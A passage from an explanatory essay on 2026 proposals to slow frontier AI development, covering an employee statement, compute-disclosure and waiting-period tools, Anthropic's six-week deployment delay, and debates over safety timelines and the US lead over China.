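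If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. This fallback makes the proposal less risky than a permanent one-sided halt. But the US would lose some of its lead during the negotiations. In the table above, a six-month pause cuts a six-month lead to between zero and two months, leaving little time for the slow, careful development that is supposed to follow.

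In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for a slowdown. Dean Ball, who signed it, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than today's (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

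The best argument for the statement is that people who disagree about when to slow down can agree to prepare. An agreement that nobody can check is unlikely to last, and the tools for checking take time to build. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without this groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to slow the pace of AI. However, preparing doesn't delay anything by itself, and if Jurkovic is right about the next year, the preparations may not be finished in time.

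*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) describes one such tool, in which companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among improving model capabilities, doing safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. Even a simple waiting period needs something like this, because otherwise a company could use the new model on unmonitored chips. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting the waiting period when a developer gives an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. Until the period ended, the developer could use that version only for safety testing.

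### Doubts about motives and feasibility

Some critics doubt that Anthropic is giving up much. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the next six weeks on their later training. Outsiders can't rule this out from the announcement, but the evaluators inside the company might be able to. A third commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause because it would be so outrageous.

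Investors did not treat the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise fits Lifland's estimate that the delay sets progress back by only a few days. It fits less well with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial". He was comparing the delay with the few months that usually separate American companies, which would be fair if the whole company stopped work for six weeks, but its research continues.

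Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company shames or tempts others into copying its safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that this success also drives others to build superintelligence faster, and that the standard Anthropic aims for is still far too low. He notes that Amodei admits a company could set a good example from second place. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, criticises the September essay as too mild, given Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

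Others doubt that anyone will agree to wait once the benefits seem close. One person Mowshowitz quotes compared asking for a delay to telling children on 19 December, with the presents already under the tree, that Christmas will be in February. This is probably a better objection to a long pause than to a 14-day wait that customers would never notice.

### What they disagree about

Much of the argument is about how long safety work takes. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years. These are slightly different targets, so both could be right. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would buy about four months, which is less than even Amodei's year. Amodei therefore needs either much longer waits or his other proposal, to block the training or use of models above certain capability levels until safety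 has improved.

That proposal depends on whether anyone can measure risk well enough. The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on risk would be ideal, because it would slow companies down only when that made people safer, but hard to run well. Companies would press assessors for favourable answers, and a hostile government could use the rule to punish a company it disliked. By December, Lifland favoured capping research compute for now, because auditors can count chips more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster.

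They disagree much less about the size of the American lead than about what it can achieve. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the AI Futures Project says four to eight months. Amodei's November essay gives international agreement a small role, while Lifland thinks it is probably essential. Parrack thinks the compute advantage matters more than the length of the lead.

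Nobody knows how China would respond to an American pause. If it paused too, the delay could grow from about a year to several, but if it sped up, the US would lose part of its lead and still face the same race. American researchers can't settle this with better simulations, but a short slowdown that Chinese officials could verify would provide some evidence. By the estimates above, a one-month halt would shorten the US lead by about a month.
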